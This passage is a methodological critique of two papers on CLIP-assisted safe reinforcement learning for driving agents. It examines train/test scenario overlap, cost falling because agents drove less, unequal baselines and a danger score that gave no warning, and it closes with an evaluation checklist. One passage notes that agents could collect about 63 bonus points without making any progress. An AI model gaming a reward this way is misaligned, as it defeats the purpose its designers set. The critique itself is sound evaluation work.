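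It is also odd that the CLIP version's catastrophe rate falls from 32.7% to 19.4% as difficulty increases, while PPO-Lagrangian's rises, as expected. Cars that drive the same distance should not become safer in heavier traffic. Idle cars on Hard and unlucky seeds on Easy could both contribute to this pattern.

#### Testing on training scenarios

MetaDrive builds its roads from numbered scenarios. The evaluation code used by Tetteh and Fleming divides each requested number by the size of the scenario pool and loads the scenario whose number is the remainder. They requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 from a pool of 10,000, so the simulator loaded scenarios 0 to 49, which also belong to the training pool.

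Few of the test scenarios may have appeared in training. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so one million training steps make at least 1,000 episodes. If training drew 1,000 scenarios at random from 10,000, each had about a 10% chance of being used. Shorter episodes would mean more draws and a higher chance. Nobody recorded which scenarios training used, so the overlap is unknown. With a pool of only 100, the cars would almost certainly have driven every test road during training.

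Even if the training and test scenarios were fully separate, the evaluation would only cover new roads of the same kind. Training an agent on Easy and then evaluating it on Hard without further training would be a stronger test of whether safety carries over.

### Lower cost from driving less

Tetteh and Fleming also used FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium racing track with seven route stages. They tested 20 policies at Level 2, which has 200 barriers, for 50 episodes each. Not one of the 1,000 episodes completed a single stage. The last column below divides average cost by average distance:

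| Method | Cost | Distance travelled | Net progress | Cost per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 | 60 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 | 25 |
| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP bonus | 21.6 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 11 |
| The same, with danger score | 22.6 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 11 |
| The same, with danger score and confidence weight | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 7 |

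Across the six methods, cost correlated strongly with distance (0.978) and net progress (0.991). Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely meant less driving and is not evidence of safer control. They acknowledge that the methods in the first two rows produce most of this correlation. The other four methods travelled similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

Distance can't fully explain the first two rows either, because PPO drove 2.5 times as far as the last method but had 22 times the cost. The barriers are densest near the route goals, so a car that gets further meets more of them, and a car stuck against a barrier can add cost at every step without moving. Cost per unit of distance is therefore not a fair way to rank the methods. They can only be compared properly once some of them complete part of the route. That should be possible at least on the easier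 Level 1, where SafeDreamer earned a return of 25.3 and each completed stage is worth 10 points.

The choice of baseline mattered even more than distance. Over 20 test episodes per policy, the full CLIP version had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. It looks 10.3 percentage points better than a PPO-Lagrangian baseline that made ten passes over each batch of training data and had a rate of 18.3%. But it looks 5.5 points worse than another that made 40 passes, as CLIP did, and had a rate of 2.5%. The second comparison is fairer, but it has only two seeds.

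### The earlier claim of advance warning

In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming presented CLIP's danger score as a way to act before a collision. PPO-Lagrangian raises its multiplier only after costs have occurred. They argued that the score rises as a car approaches a barrier, so adding it to the update would raise the multiplier earlier.

The September study appears to be a revision of the June paper. Both have the same authors, call their method VLM-Safe-RL, and report the same FormulaOne training costs for PPO (217.0 on Level 1 and 269.2 on Level 2). The September study doesn't cite the June paper, but it describes an "earlier evaluation" of MetaDrive with the same catastrophe rates on Easy and Medium. The two papers should therefore count as one line of evidence, with the September results replacing the June ones where they conflict.

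The June paper and the September study conflict on whether CLIP gives any warning of a collision. The June paper illustrated the warning with a single FormulaOne episode in which the danger score rose several steps before the cost. For the September study, Tetteh and Fleming tested 360 episodes from six trained policies, three for each of two methods. For each step without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within a set number of steps, from 1 to 40. They then calculated the chance that a score was higher on a step followed by a collision within that window than on a step that wasn't. For a useful danger signal, that chance would be well above 50%, but all 96 results for the CLIP scores were between 14.9% and 49.7%.

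Reversing the score could make a chance of 14.9% useful, but most of that effect came from differences between whole episodes. After adjustment for those differences, all the results were between 32% and 50%, and the confidence weight, even when reversed, missed the study's 60% threshold for useful warning. The study did not run this test on MetaDrive.

The danger score was also too weak to affect training. The multiplier responds to

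$$g = (J_C - d) + 0.01\,(\bar{c} - 0.5)$$

where $J_C$ is the average episodic cost, $d$ is the budget and $\bar{c}$ is the average danger score. With the typical FormulaOne value of 0.624 for $\bar{c}$, the second term is 0.0012, while the first was typically about 15 above or below zero. Recalculating the recorded updates without the danger score changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036. An average over a whole batch of episodes could not provide timely warning anyway, because it discards the order of events.

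The June paper also reported that the CLIP version was the only method on FormulaOne to stay within budget on most seeds and still earn a substantial return, of about 32. That return included the CLIP bonus, and in evaluation without the bonus, the return was 0.06. With an average score of 0.635, a bonus weight of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a car could collect about 63 points without making any progress, before the confidence weight reduced that amount.

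On MetaDrive, the two evaluations also disagree about where the gain was:

| Catastrophe rate, PPO-Lagrangian → with CLIP | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 30% → 35% | 41% → 26% | 33% → 31% |
| September | 14.0% → 32.7% | 26.0% → 28.0% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

In June, Tetteh and Fleming found a gain on Medium, with an interval of −26 to −5 points, and none on Hard. In September, the gain on Medium disappeared because PPO-Lagrangian's rate fell by 15 points while the CLIP version's rate hardly changed. For the September evaluation, they fixed the traffic during tests, started a fresh simulator for every episode and ran 50 episodes per policy instead of 20. The trained policies also differed, so it isn't clear which change removed the gain.

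They also described the June test scenarios as unseen, because they had raised the pool from 100 to 10,000. According to the September account, that evaluation still used a pool of 100. Either way, the test would have loaded scenarios from the training pool, because 10,000 is divisible by both 100 and 10,000.

### A checklist

Before accepting that one method is safer than another:

- Compare returns without any bonus that only one method received in training.
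- Check task completion, distance and episode length alongside cost, and look for episodes with no cost and little return.
- Give the baseline the same training settings and the same amount of tuning as the new method.
- Use at least five seeds, or ten on hard tasks, and publish the result of every seed.
- Calculate intervals over training runs, not over episodes from the same few policies.
- Train both methods a second time, and compare the gain with the difference between repeat runs.
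- Change map size, traffic and other sources of difficulty one at a time.
- Record which scenarios the simulator actually loads, and test on scenarios that training never used.
- Confirm that each saved policy is the trained one. One FormulaOne run had saved only its untrained starting policy, which would have raised its method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1.
- Check whether two papers share authors, runs or figures before counting them as independent support.
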